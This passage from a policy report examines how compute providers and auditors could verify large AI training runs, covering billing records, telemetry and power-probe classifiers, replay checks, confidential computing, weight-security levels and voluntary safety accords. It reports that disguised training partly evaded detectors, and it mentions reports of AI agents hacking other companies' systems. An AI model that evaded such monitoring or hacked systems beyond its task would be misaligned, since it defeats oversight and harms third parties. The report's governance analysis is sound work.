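Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they no longer expected a false report to protect them.

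The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than Larkfield's handling of passwords last March. Still, the old system in Gujarat had the same basic arrangement as most cloud certification. FedRAMP has seen the pressure this creates. According to ProPublica, it encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to put in an official report. A former reviewer said two firms hired by Microsoft had privately admitted struggling to get the information they needed on GCC High. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet.

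A scheme owner could copy the Gujarat design fairly directly. Larkfield would pay its fee into a common fund and the scheme owner would choose the assessor by lot, so Larkfield could no longer replace a strict assessor with a more lenient one. A second firm would retest a few controls without warning.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 a former client using the pseudonym DeepDelver accused Delve, an American start-up that sells audit-preparation software, of producing worthless SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) drew on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft reports. The drafts allegedly contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the client had filled in its own details, and their wording was almost identical from company to company. DeepDelver also claimed that most clients went through two audit firms that operated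 from India but used American addresses.

Delve's founders deny the accusations. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that they called the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, Delve later said that its templates were only starting points, removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered free repeat audits. No court has ruled on the accusations.

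If the allegations are true, buyers could hardly have detected the problem from the reports they received. Each report may have looked normal by itself, and the repetition appeared only when someone compared hundreds of them, which a scheme owner could do but a single customer could not. Delve claimed more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, so one weak source of reports could have affected buyers in many jurisdictions. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on flawed certifications.

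A careful reader could have caught some of it. DeepDelver describes one report whose stated scope was five categories of criteria, including privacy, although the auditor tested only security. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* notes that organisations may accept SOC 2 reports without examining their scope or method.

### Whether reputation is enough

A provider that breaks its promises will lose customers only if they learn of the breach, care about it, and are able to leave. Some people think formal enforcement matters little because of this risk, but their argument depends on all three conditions.

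Breaches of voluntary promises often become known late and by accident. The Delve allegations followed a leak, and the SEC paid AiNET for about six years. Nobody knows how many breaches have gone undiscovered. Large thefts of personal data are more likely to come out, because many countries require companies to disclose them and the stolen records tend to turn up. A provider that skips a promised check is much less likely to be caught if no theft follows.

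Buyers sometimes care a great deal. Membership of Benesse's correspondence courses fell from about 3.65 million in April 2014 to 2.71 million a year later, partly because Benesse suspended its direct-mail advertising after the theft, but also because many parents cancelled. Business customers may care less if they bought the certificate's assurance mainly to satisfy their own auditors, since a doubtful report will satisfy them until somebody challenges it.

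Leaving is the hardest part for customers of a compute provider. The Justice Department could not easily stop using GCC High after moving its staff there, and voluntary codes on moving between clouds did so little that the EU replaced them with law. The hospital would need months to transfer its records and retrain its staff. Larkfield's AI developer might have fewer files to move, but it would need another provider with thousands of suitable chips free at once. A right to cancel at 90 days' notice, like the one in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, puts pressure on a provider only when such a cluster is available elsewhere.

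## What a compute provider can observe and confirm about a training run

Larkfield can lose customers for breaking a promise about AI training only if somebody notices. Suppose it signs a code that requires it to report every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP at its Columbus site. The monitoring body can enforce this only if Larkfield can determine how large a run is and someone else can check its answer.

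Larkfield already knows who the customer is, how many chips it rents, for how many hours, and how much power the chips draw. It can infer whether the chips are training a model and roughly how much computation they have done. But without the customer's code and data, it cannot know what data the model was trained on, which tests the developer ran, or how the model behaves.

### Four capacities

The idea that providers should use what they see comes largely from *Governing Through the Cloud*. In it, Heim and colleagues compared compute providers with banks, which have to keep records, check who their customers are and help stop illegal payments. They described four capacities of a compute provider:

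- Securing means protecting the models and training data in its data centres from theft and sabotage.
- Record keeping means retaining information about customers and their use of the machines.
- Verifying means actively checking who a customer is and whether its work matches what it declared.
- Enforcing means limiting or cutting off a customer that breaks the rules.

Heim and colleagues rated record keeping as highly feasible because providers already do most of it for billing. Cutting off an account is also routine, but a provider can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. They thought ordinary security was probably good enough against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed expert teams.

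Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 proposed mechanisms two years later and largely agreed about the simplest ones. Billing records are usable now, and so is software that recognises training, provided that customers cooperate. Ansari was more doubtful about verification. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' self-reported computation figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

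### What the provider's records contain

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several. Providers typically record a customer's name, payment details and IP addresses, the hardware it rents and for how long, and each cluster's power use and network traffic. Some also record how busy each chip is.

These records vary in reliability. A customer supplies its name and address and can lie about them, which is why know-your-customer checks exist. The customer has little influence over the number of chips and hours on its bill, because Larkfield's systems assign the machines.

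Larkfield could alter its own records, but an outside auditor can compare them with evidence from other companies, such as electricity bills. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If Larkfield reported 25,000 such chips at Columbus, the auditor would expect the site to draw about 25 megawatts when the chips were busy. Larkfield would need to explain a bill that showed 50 megawatts.

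### Estimating the computation

A provider can estimate the total by multiplying four numbers:

total computation = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

A chip's peak rate is the most operations it can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of this peak that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another.

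Suppose the AI developer rents 25,000 chips at Columbus, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and reaches 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The run reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after a million seconds, or about 12 days, and 10²⁶ after ten million seconds, or about 116 days. Laws on large models have used both compute totals as thresholds.

Larkfield knows the number of chips and the time from its bills, so utilisation is usually the least certain number. An error in utilisation changes the result in the same proportion:

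| Utilisation | Computation in 116 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 154 days |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 116 days |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 93 days |
| 100% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 46 days |

No real run reaches 100%, but Larkfield can use that figure to set a firm limit. If the developer had the cluster for less than 46 days, it can't have performed 10²⁶ FLOP there, whatever the workload.

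The limit holds only if the peak rate is right, and many chips have a higher peak rate when they use less precise numbers. Heim and colleagues wrote that 10²⁶ FLOP would take around 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for that cluster, so they seem to have assumed a lower rate or left a margin.

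*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, contains a real calculation of this kind for the EU's AI Act. It estimates the larger model's training compute using utilisation figures measured at each stage of training the smaller one. The result is 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% would have given. The report calls 30% conservative, but assuming low utilisation makes it more likely that a run over a reporting threshold will be recorded as under it. If Larkfield underestimated by the same factor, it would record a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP as 5 × 10²⁵ and never report it.

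A code would have to fix a utilisation figure or require providers to measure utilisation. Otherwise, two providers could report different compute totals for identical runs, and a Japanese regulator could not compare a total from Ohio with one from Osaka. Providers can measure utilisation because chips contain counters for operations and memory traffic. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers state clearly in their terms of service how they collect and use this data.

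Even an accurate total of a customer's computation gives only an upper limit for any single model, because the developer could spend its 116 days on one large run, on ten small ones, or on answering users' questions. If a developer uses several providers, as Anthropic does, no single provider may be able to calculate the total alone. Providers can ask customers to declare how they divided their computation, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that ordinary accounting might not detect a deliberately false declaration.

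### Telling training from other work

To divide up the total, Larkfield needs to know which chips are training a model and which are running a finished one (inference). The two leave different physical traces. In inference, the chips only run the model forward to compute its answer. In training, they also work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, then update it. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

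In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used this difference to train a classifier, a program that sorts work into categories. Once a second, they read nine counters built into the chips, including power, temperature and memory use. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, in machines with up to eight chips each. The classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without seeing the customer's code or data. It was more than 99% accurate on a chip model that they had left out of its training data.

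This is better than the 95% that Heim and colleagues reported from earlier research. They warned that the earlier researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that real customers would be more varied. The new study covers more hardware, but its researchers also chose the workloads. Its experiments used about 117 chip-hours in total, which the cluster at Columbus would use in 17 seconds.

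The classifier also labelled about 3% of other work as training. If Larkfield ran it on 1,000 jobs that were not training, it would get about 30 false alarms, perhaps many more than the large runs on its machines. To reduce this problem, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider first pick out the few customers whose clusters are big enough for a very large run and ask them what they are doing. It would then use the classifier to check their answers and follow up when the result is unclear.

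Someone also has to set the confidence threshold at which the classifier raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a threshold low enough to catch every run, and a provider to prefer one high enough that it rarely flags legitimate customers. If a code let its signatories choose the threshold, they could set it so high that the classifier hardly ever produced a report.

The result also depends on accurate counter readings. Larkfield controls the software that reads the counters on its managed platform, but customers control it on bare machines and could alter the reported readings. A company that trains models on its own hardware, as Meta does, would be reporting on itself. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), current chips provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust.

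An auditor could measure the electricity from outside instead of using the counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. They could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy from the current alone, even for AI models absent from the classifier's training data. The auditor would own the probe and would not have to rely on Larkfield's word, but would need access to the machines and probably a permanent presence on site. Gargiulo and Kulp have not yet shown that the method works on other chips.

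The same kind of probe can also check whether a chip is doing only the work its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 while it did only declared work, then looked for anything that didn't match. Using 23.4 hours of recordings and a small model, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is still uncertain.

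An alarm in Kimpson's test shows that work was undeclared, but not that it was training. A customer that switched to a new simulation program without declaring it would also set off the alarm. The reference recordings have to be complete and uncorrupted. If they leave out some of the declared work, the monitor may raise constant false alarms, and if somebody has corrupted them, it can miss training without any warning. An inspector would have to watch the recordings being made, and they would have to be made on several days, because when Kimpson used a reference from a single day, the test flagged 29% of the same declared inference work on other days.

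Metering the whole building's power would be easier than putting probes on 25,000 chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the regular rhythm that training steps produce in a site's power draw. Its method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, but the paper tested it only on simulated data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out how to use a record of a site's power use to set an upper limit on its total computation, since every operation uses energy.

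The three studies on real chips also tested deliberately disguised training and detected most of it, but the detection rate fell to 43% in the hardest case Rahman and Tajdari tried. The methods have therefore not yet been shown to be reliable against a customer determined to hide its activity.

### Repeating part of a declared run

Power readings can't show which data a model learned from. To check this, somebody has to see part of the work itself, and most proposals involve repeating a sample of it:

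1. During training, the developer saves the state of the model at intervals, with a record of the data it used in between. It gives the auditor a hash of each item, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the item later.
2. The auditor picks some intervals at random and asks for the saved material.
3. The auditor checks the material against the hashes, repeats the training from the start of each chosen interval, and compares the result with the state that the developer saved.

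According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), re-running part of a training run can confirm almost every property of the run, including the model's design and its data. The developer must first hand over the full record of the run, so the checking would take place in a data centre that both sides trust.

Two honest parties can still get slightly different results. *OVIG* (2026), which presents one such method, explains that different chips and software can round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The auditor therefore has to allow some difference to avoid failing honest developers, but allowing too much could let a false record through. If auditors in two countries used different limits, the same run could pass in one country and fail in the other.

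In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to make the check less work for everyone. The developer supplies evidence of its training, data and evaluations, and the verifier compares quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour and only occasionally asks for a replay. The method can also determine whether a particular item was in the training data. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, which are small compared with a model that needs 25,000 chips.

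Other work covers fine-tuning, in which a provider adapts an existing model for a customer. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses sealed records of each training step to choose which parts of the training to repeat, but the auditor must see the model's saved states and the data batches for those parts. A customer checking work it paid for may accept this. The developer at Columbus would be much more reluctant to show its model to Larkfield, which rents machines to the developer's competitors.

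### Confidential computing

Confidential computing could let the developer prove something about its run without showing Larkfield the model. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that protects a program and its data from everyone else, including the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent AI chips. The hardware encrypts data in the machine's memory and on the links between chips, using keys the operator never has. It also measures the software at launch and signs the measurement. This process, called remote attestation, is different from the attestation reports that auditors write.

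Suppose a code requires the developer to test its model for help with cyberattacks. The developer and the auditor first agree on a test program, which the developer runs on the model inside the protected environment to produce a score. The auditor checks the signature, confirms that the measurement matches the agreed program, and reads the score. Neither Larkfield nor the auditor sees the model. A training program could similarly produce a hash of the data it used, so that an auditor could later confirm that a given data set was used in the run.

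An auditor in Osaka can check the signature as easily as one in Ohio without trusting Larkfield, but they both have to trust the chip manufacturer, because the signature traces back to its keys. A government that already worries about American control of its cloud providers may not want its evidence to depend on an American chip company too.

The proof also covers less than it may seem to. A signed measurement shows only which program started, so the auditor still has to read the program and check that it does what the developer claims. A matching hash shows that two data sets are identical, but not whether they contain dangerous material. A good score shows only how one version of the model did on one test.

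In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these uses in production. The technology has improved since. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for inference with an 8-billion-parameter model and near zero with a 70-billion-parameter one. Those figures don't show how much a training run across thousands of machines would slow down. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says full-scale training is often impractical inside the most widely available environments, which protect ordinary processors but not AI chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) says the protection in Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips is publicly documented, but none of the four large model vendors it examined offers that protection through the interfaces customers use.

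It is cheaper to train on ordinary machines and use the protected environment only for checking. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records hashes during fine-tuning, and the customer can later have selected parts recomputed inside a protected processor. The model's parameters never leave that processor in readable form. This combines the replay method with confidentiality, but it requires trusting the processor's maker.

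Confidential computing also reduces what Larkfield can see. It would still know how many chips the developer rented, for how long, and how much power the chips drew, but it could no longer inspect the workload if something seemed wrong. A code that encouraged this protection would need to specify what the customer must prove in return.

### Finding work that nobody declared

Repeating a declared run can show that the declaration is true, but not that the operator declared all its work. To detect undeclared work, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that computes hashes of all the data entering and leaving a data centre through its cables. The operator keeps the data. An auditor can later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether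 declared work produced that data. The device would not stop an undeclared run, but it is meant to make it infeasible to get the results out secretly.

The auditor would need to check only a random sample of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in a thousand. Optical splitters let each side see what passes along the cable, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Somebody must still watch the building for other connections. The device exists only as a design, and its inventors expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

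Other proposals would have the chips keep the record. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could issue signed certificates stating the size of a workload or how many hours they had been active. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more detailed version, in which a separate processor attaches a signed receipt to each intermediate result. The receipt states how much computation went into the result and can include hashes of the data. Adding up the receipts from the start of training to the finished model would give the total computation for that model, which Larkfield's bills cannot provide.

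Ansari classifies such metering as still needing research, so Larkfield could not base a promise on it today. H100 chips already count their operations, but their designers meant the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

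Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that seven still relied on an older method, on-site inspection. Four included verification on the chip, four included cryptographic proof of training, and three included re-running declared work.

### Checks that an auditor could repeat

If a run at Columbus ended in August and an auditor arrives in November, the auditor can recalculate the total computation from stored records but can no longer use a probe to measure the chips during the run. The auditor can still replay part of the run if the developer saved the necessary data. A code would therefore have to specify in advance which readings and files its signatories and their customers must keep.

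| Fact | How someone could confirm it | Could an outside auditor repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Company registers, ownership documents and payment records | Yes, with access to the documents |
| Number and type of chips | Purchase records and an inspection of the site | Yes, while the chips are still there |
| Hours of use | Billing records and system logs | Partly; the auditor can reread the logs and compare them with power use |
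| Power | The electricity company's meter | Yes, from the electricity company's records |
| Whether the work was training | Chip counters or an external current probe | Only from stored readings once the run has ended; the external probe has worked on single chips in a laboratory |
| Total computation | The four-number formula or measurements from the chips | Yes for the formula, if the provider recorded its assumptions; measurements depend on trustworthy counters |
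| Training data | Replay of sampled intervals, or a signed record from a protected environment | Possibly, if the developer kept the data and saved states; tests so far have used small models |
| Evaluations run | Repeating the test on the saved model, or a signed result from a protected environment | Yes, with access to the same version of the model or to the signed result |
| Model behaviour | Direct testing of the model | Yes for the same tests on the same version; they can't cover every situation |

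## Safety commitments for large training runs

Larkfield can prove how many chips its largest customer rented at Columbus, but governments and other customers may want it to promise something about the run as well. It could make four commitments:

- Protect model weights from theft. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.
- Record every training run above a threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, and report it to a named authority.
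- Serve such runs only for developers with a valid safety assessment.
- Suspend service when an authority with the legal power to decide finds that a run or model is dangerous.

A code or certificate can make a company's commitment count in other countries under five conditions. The company must have control over whether it keeps the commitment, and someone must be able to measure whether it did. Assessors need an agreed standard, and an independent auditor needs access to the evidence. Other countries must also be willing to accept the result.

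| | Measurable? | Within the provider's control? | Agreed standard? | Open to independent audit? | Acceptable to other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect weights | Mostly; an auditor can test safeguards but can't prove that no theft occurred | Partly; the developer controls its own staff and software | Yes for ordinary security, no for defence against states | Yes, until the details become secret | Probably, at the lower levels |
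| Report large runs | Yes, apart from the uncertainty about utilisation | Yes, for its own machines | No common threshold or counting rule | Yes, from stored records | Probably, if the reports stay confidential |
| Require a safety assessment | Only whether the developer has one | Yes, unless a contract already obliges it to serve the customer | No | Yes, for the existence of the assessment | Doubtful |
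| Suspend on a lawful finding | Yes | Yes, for rented machines | No | Yes, from system logs | Only if the country trusts the authority that made the finding |

### Weight security and RAND's five levels

Weight security is the commitment closest to what Larkfield's existing certificates cover. An ISO/IEC 27001 audit already checks much of what protects the weights, such as door access and administrator passwords, but the certificate doesn't show which kinds of attacker the safeguards would stop. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and proposed five security levels based on the attackers each level would stop.

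| Level | Attackers that the system should stop | Example of a measure | Existing standard in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication | A US government maturity model for network access, at its lowest stage |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers | Guarded data centres; weights kept only on servers | NIST's framework for secure software development |
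| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Frequent sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices | NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information |

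Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. A FedRAMP High approval is therefore only one of many measures SL4 requires, and a provider that has one may still be far from that level. A FedRAMP approval for Larkfield probably wouldn't cover the AI developer's separate cluster.

RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details at SL3. Above that, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. An assessor could turn SL1 and SL2 into a checklist without much controversy, but would have to take a side in this dispute to certify a provider at SL4.

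Larkfield also controls only some of the measures. It can guard the building, sweep it for devices and offer confidential computing, but the developer decides how many of its researchers may read the weights. If one of them copies the model to a laptop in San Francisco, every safeguard at Columbus may still have worked, and it would be unfair to say Larkfield broke its promise. The commitment should therefore name the measures Larkfield will maintain, and the developer would need a matching certificate for the rest.

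Some of the stronger measures are easy to test, such as a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system. An auditor in any country could test the limit by trying to send data faster. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second, copying the whole model would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, which gives Larkfield's staff time to notice. RAND's experts heatedly debated whether such limits are worth having, and some thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

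*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a draft standard for the highest security level. It is an addition to NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls behind FedRAMP, so that organisations that already use those controls can see what is new. Its threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights of a protected model would have to stay in enclaves, each inside a single building, and large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites.

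Two features of the draft would make cross-border recognition difficult. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves each facility, so the approval is a first-party check. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. If Larkfield's vetting relied on American intelligence files, a German assessor couldn't examine it.

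The Common Criteria address a similar problem by limiting general recognition to shallow evaluations. Certificates for weight security could likewise be generally recognised up to SL2 or SL3, with separate arrangements between close allies for higher levels. Even SL3 might be demanding today. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though none of them states its level publicly.

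Securing the weights doesn't protect everything a rival would want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that knowledge of how to build a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. Safeguards in Larkfield's machine hall can't prevent that kind of leak.

### Reporting large runs

Larkfield can estimate the size of a run from its own records, so the second commitment is difficult mostly because it requires agreement on rules. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the threshold in the EU's AI Act (10²⁵) but below the threshold in California's law on frontier AI (10²⁶). A code would need a threshold, a method for counting FLOP, and a named authority to receive the report.

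It would also have to deal with developers that split a run between providers. If providers report only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer can do 6 × 10²⁵ at Columbus and the same amount with another provider, and neither will report anything. If each provider instead reported runs from 10²⁵ FLOP and the authority added up the reports for each customer, the developer would need at least eleven providers to reach 10²⁶ unnoticed. The lower threshold would produce more reports about harmless work, but it would make avoiding detection slow and expensive.

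As Heim and colleagues describe, a 2023 US executive order began a process to require cloud providers to report foreign customers' training of highly capable models. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes broader reporting requirements. American companies would notify their government of large data centres, frontier training runs and large foreign computing jobs. Auditors of the biggest data centres could later receive detailed but anonymised usage reports, and any unreported training run would have to stop.

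Under a voluntary code, Larkfield might at first report only the customer's name, the number of chips, the dates and the estimated computation, all of which it already has. The developer would still worry about who reads the report, since competitors could learn a good deal about its next model from the size and date of a run. If the cluster were in Osaka, the developer might also object to a Japanese authority passing the report to others. Countries could reduce this problem by recognising each other's counting methods without exchanging customers' names.

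### Safety assessments and suspension

Under the third commitment, Larkfield turns away any developer that lacks a valid safety assessment. Checking this is simple if the assessment is a document with a date, a scope and an assessor's name. Deciding what the assessment should contain is much harder, because the model doesn't exist on the first day of a training run. The assessor can examine the developer's procedures, its security and perhaps its previous model, but can't test the new model until it has been partly trained.

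Suppose the assessment expires on day 80 of a 116-day run. If Larkfield stops the run, the developer loses time, perhaps only because an audit was late. If it doesn't, the commitment only requires a valid assessment on the first day. A code could allow a grace period of, say, 30 days, during which the developer may continue training but not release the model.

Assessors have no agreed standard for how much danger is too much, and ISO/IEC 42001 largely leaves that decision to the developer. Larkfield would therefore be enforcing whatever standard the assessor used. Enforcing that standard jointly with competitors would also create a legal problem, because an agreement among providers to refuse certain customers can break competition law. Approval by a public authority might reduce that risk, but a code that providers wrote among themselves would lack that approval.

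Suspension depends even more on public authorities. The developer can usually resume from its last saved state, but if each chip rents for $2 an hour, 25,000 idle chips cost $1.2 million a day, and somebody has to pay this if the finding turns out to be wrong. Larkfield would need a contract that allows the suspension and protects it from a claim for damages.

The code must also specify whose findings trigger a suspension. If a German authority decides that a model in training at Columbus is dangerous, an American developer will ask why that should stop its work in Ohio. Larkfield could promise to obey the authorities of the country where the machines are, but the promise would have no effect if that country's government never made such findings. It could instead accept findings from a listed group of countries, which would require those countries to trust one another's judgement about AI.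 The suspension should also cover only the run or model in question, because the same developer may be running a finished model that hospitals use.

### Rules for developers and rules for hosts

The most detailed existing instrument is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Article 56 of the AI Act provides for such codes, and the European Commission released this one in July 2025, according to CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. In August, the Commission and a board of member states accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

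That chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose such risk, although a developer can try to rebut the presumption. Signatories commit to adopting a safety and security framework, which artificialintelligenceact.eu describes as a process for keeping systemic risks "acceptable". They also set a security goal that specifies which kinds of attackers they intend to resist, much as RAND's security levels do.

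Developers can decline to sign the code, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the binding duties behind it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It supervises developers itself, whereas a private body monitors compliance with the EU Cloud Code.

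The AI Act calls these developers "providers", a term that doesn't include cloud providers that only rent out machines. So neither the Act's rules for general-purpose models nor the code places a direct duty on Larkfield as a host, though it may have an indirect one. If the developer at Columbus has signed the code, it has to secure its weights wherever they are, and it will probably write that into its contract with Larkfield. The developer's duties apply to models sold in the EU, even if they were trained in Ohio.

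The Frontier AI Safety Commitments also concern developers. Sixteen companies made them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all run large clouds, signed the commitments but made no promise about the models their customers train.

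On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which some reports call by its subtitle, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It followed reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers:

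- Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks whether those controls work.
- An external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The accord doesn't define who may act as auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone has to publish the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, but the gap is plain from the accord's text. The signatories agreed at a December meeting to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company would still choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement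 that produced false readings in Gujarat.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation. National Law Review objects that breaking a voluntary commitment has no legal consequence. That is true of the accord itself, but the FTC might take action against a company that falsely claims in public to follow it, as it did against RagingWire over the Privacy Shield.

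SpaceX signed the accord and also rents a large cluster to Anthropic. It promised controls over the models it develops and deploys, but not over those Anthropic trains on the cluster. Anthropic is bound by the accord only because it signed too. The accord would not apply to a training run on the same cluster by a developer that hadn't signed.

American states have moved towards binding rules. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They must explain how they use outside assessors, but the act as signed doesn't require an audit. Lawmakers in California and Illinois have drafted bills that would. All of these duties fall on the developer.

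An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have applied directly to hosts and contained a version of the fourth commitment, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to find out whether a customer meant to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down that customer's machines promptly.

### Whether companies kept earlier pledges

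Companies made similar promises in 2023, when the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, reporting and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen signatories on specific indicators for each commitment, giving points for behaviour they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

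Weight security scored lowest, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Those eleven may still have protected their models, because the method couldn't distinguish companies that neglected security from those that kept their defences private. Some secrecy is sensible, since detailed descriptions of defences may help attackers. A certificate is designed for this situation, because an assessor can examine the defences privately and publish only the conclusion.

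The Seoul commitments produced more documents but raised similar doubts about their substance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measured the quality of the written commitments and did not show whether companies kept them.

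No organisation is responsible for settling disputes about the Seoul commitments. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking them by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without full information about its safety tests. Google had published documentation some weeks after the release and said it was honouring its commitments. Under a code with a monitoring body, someone could have filed a complaint and received a decision.

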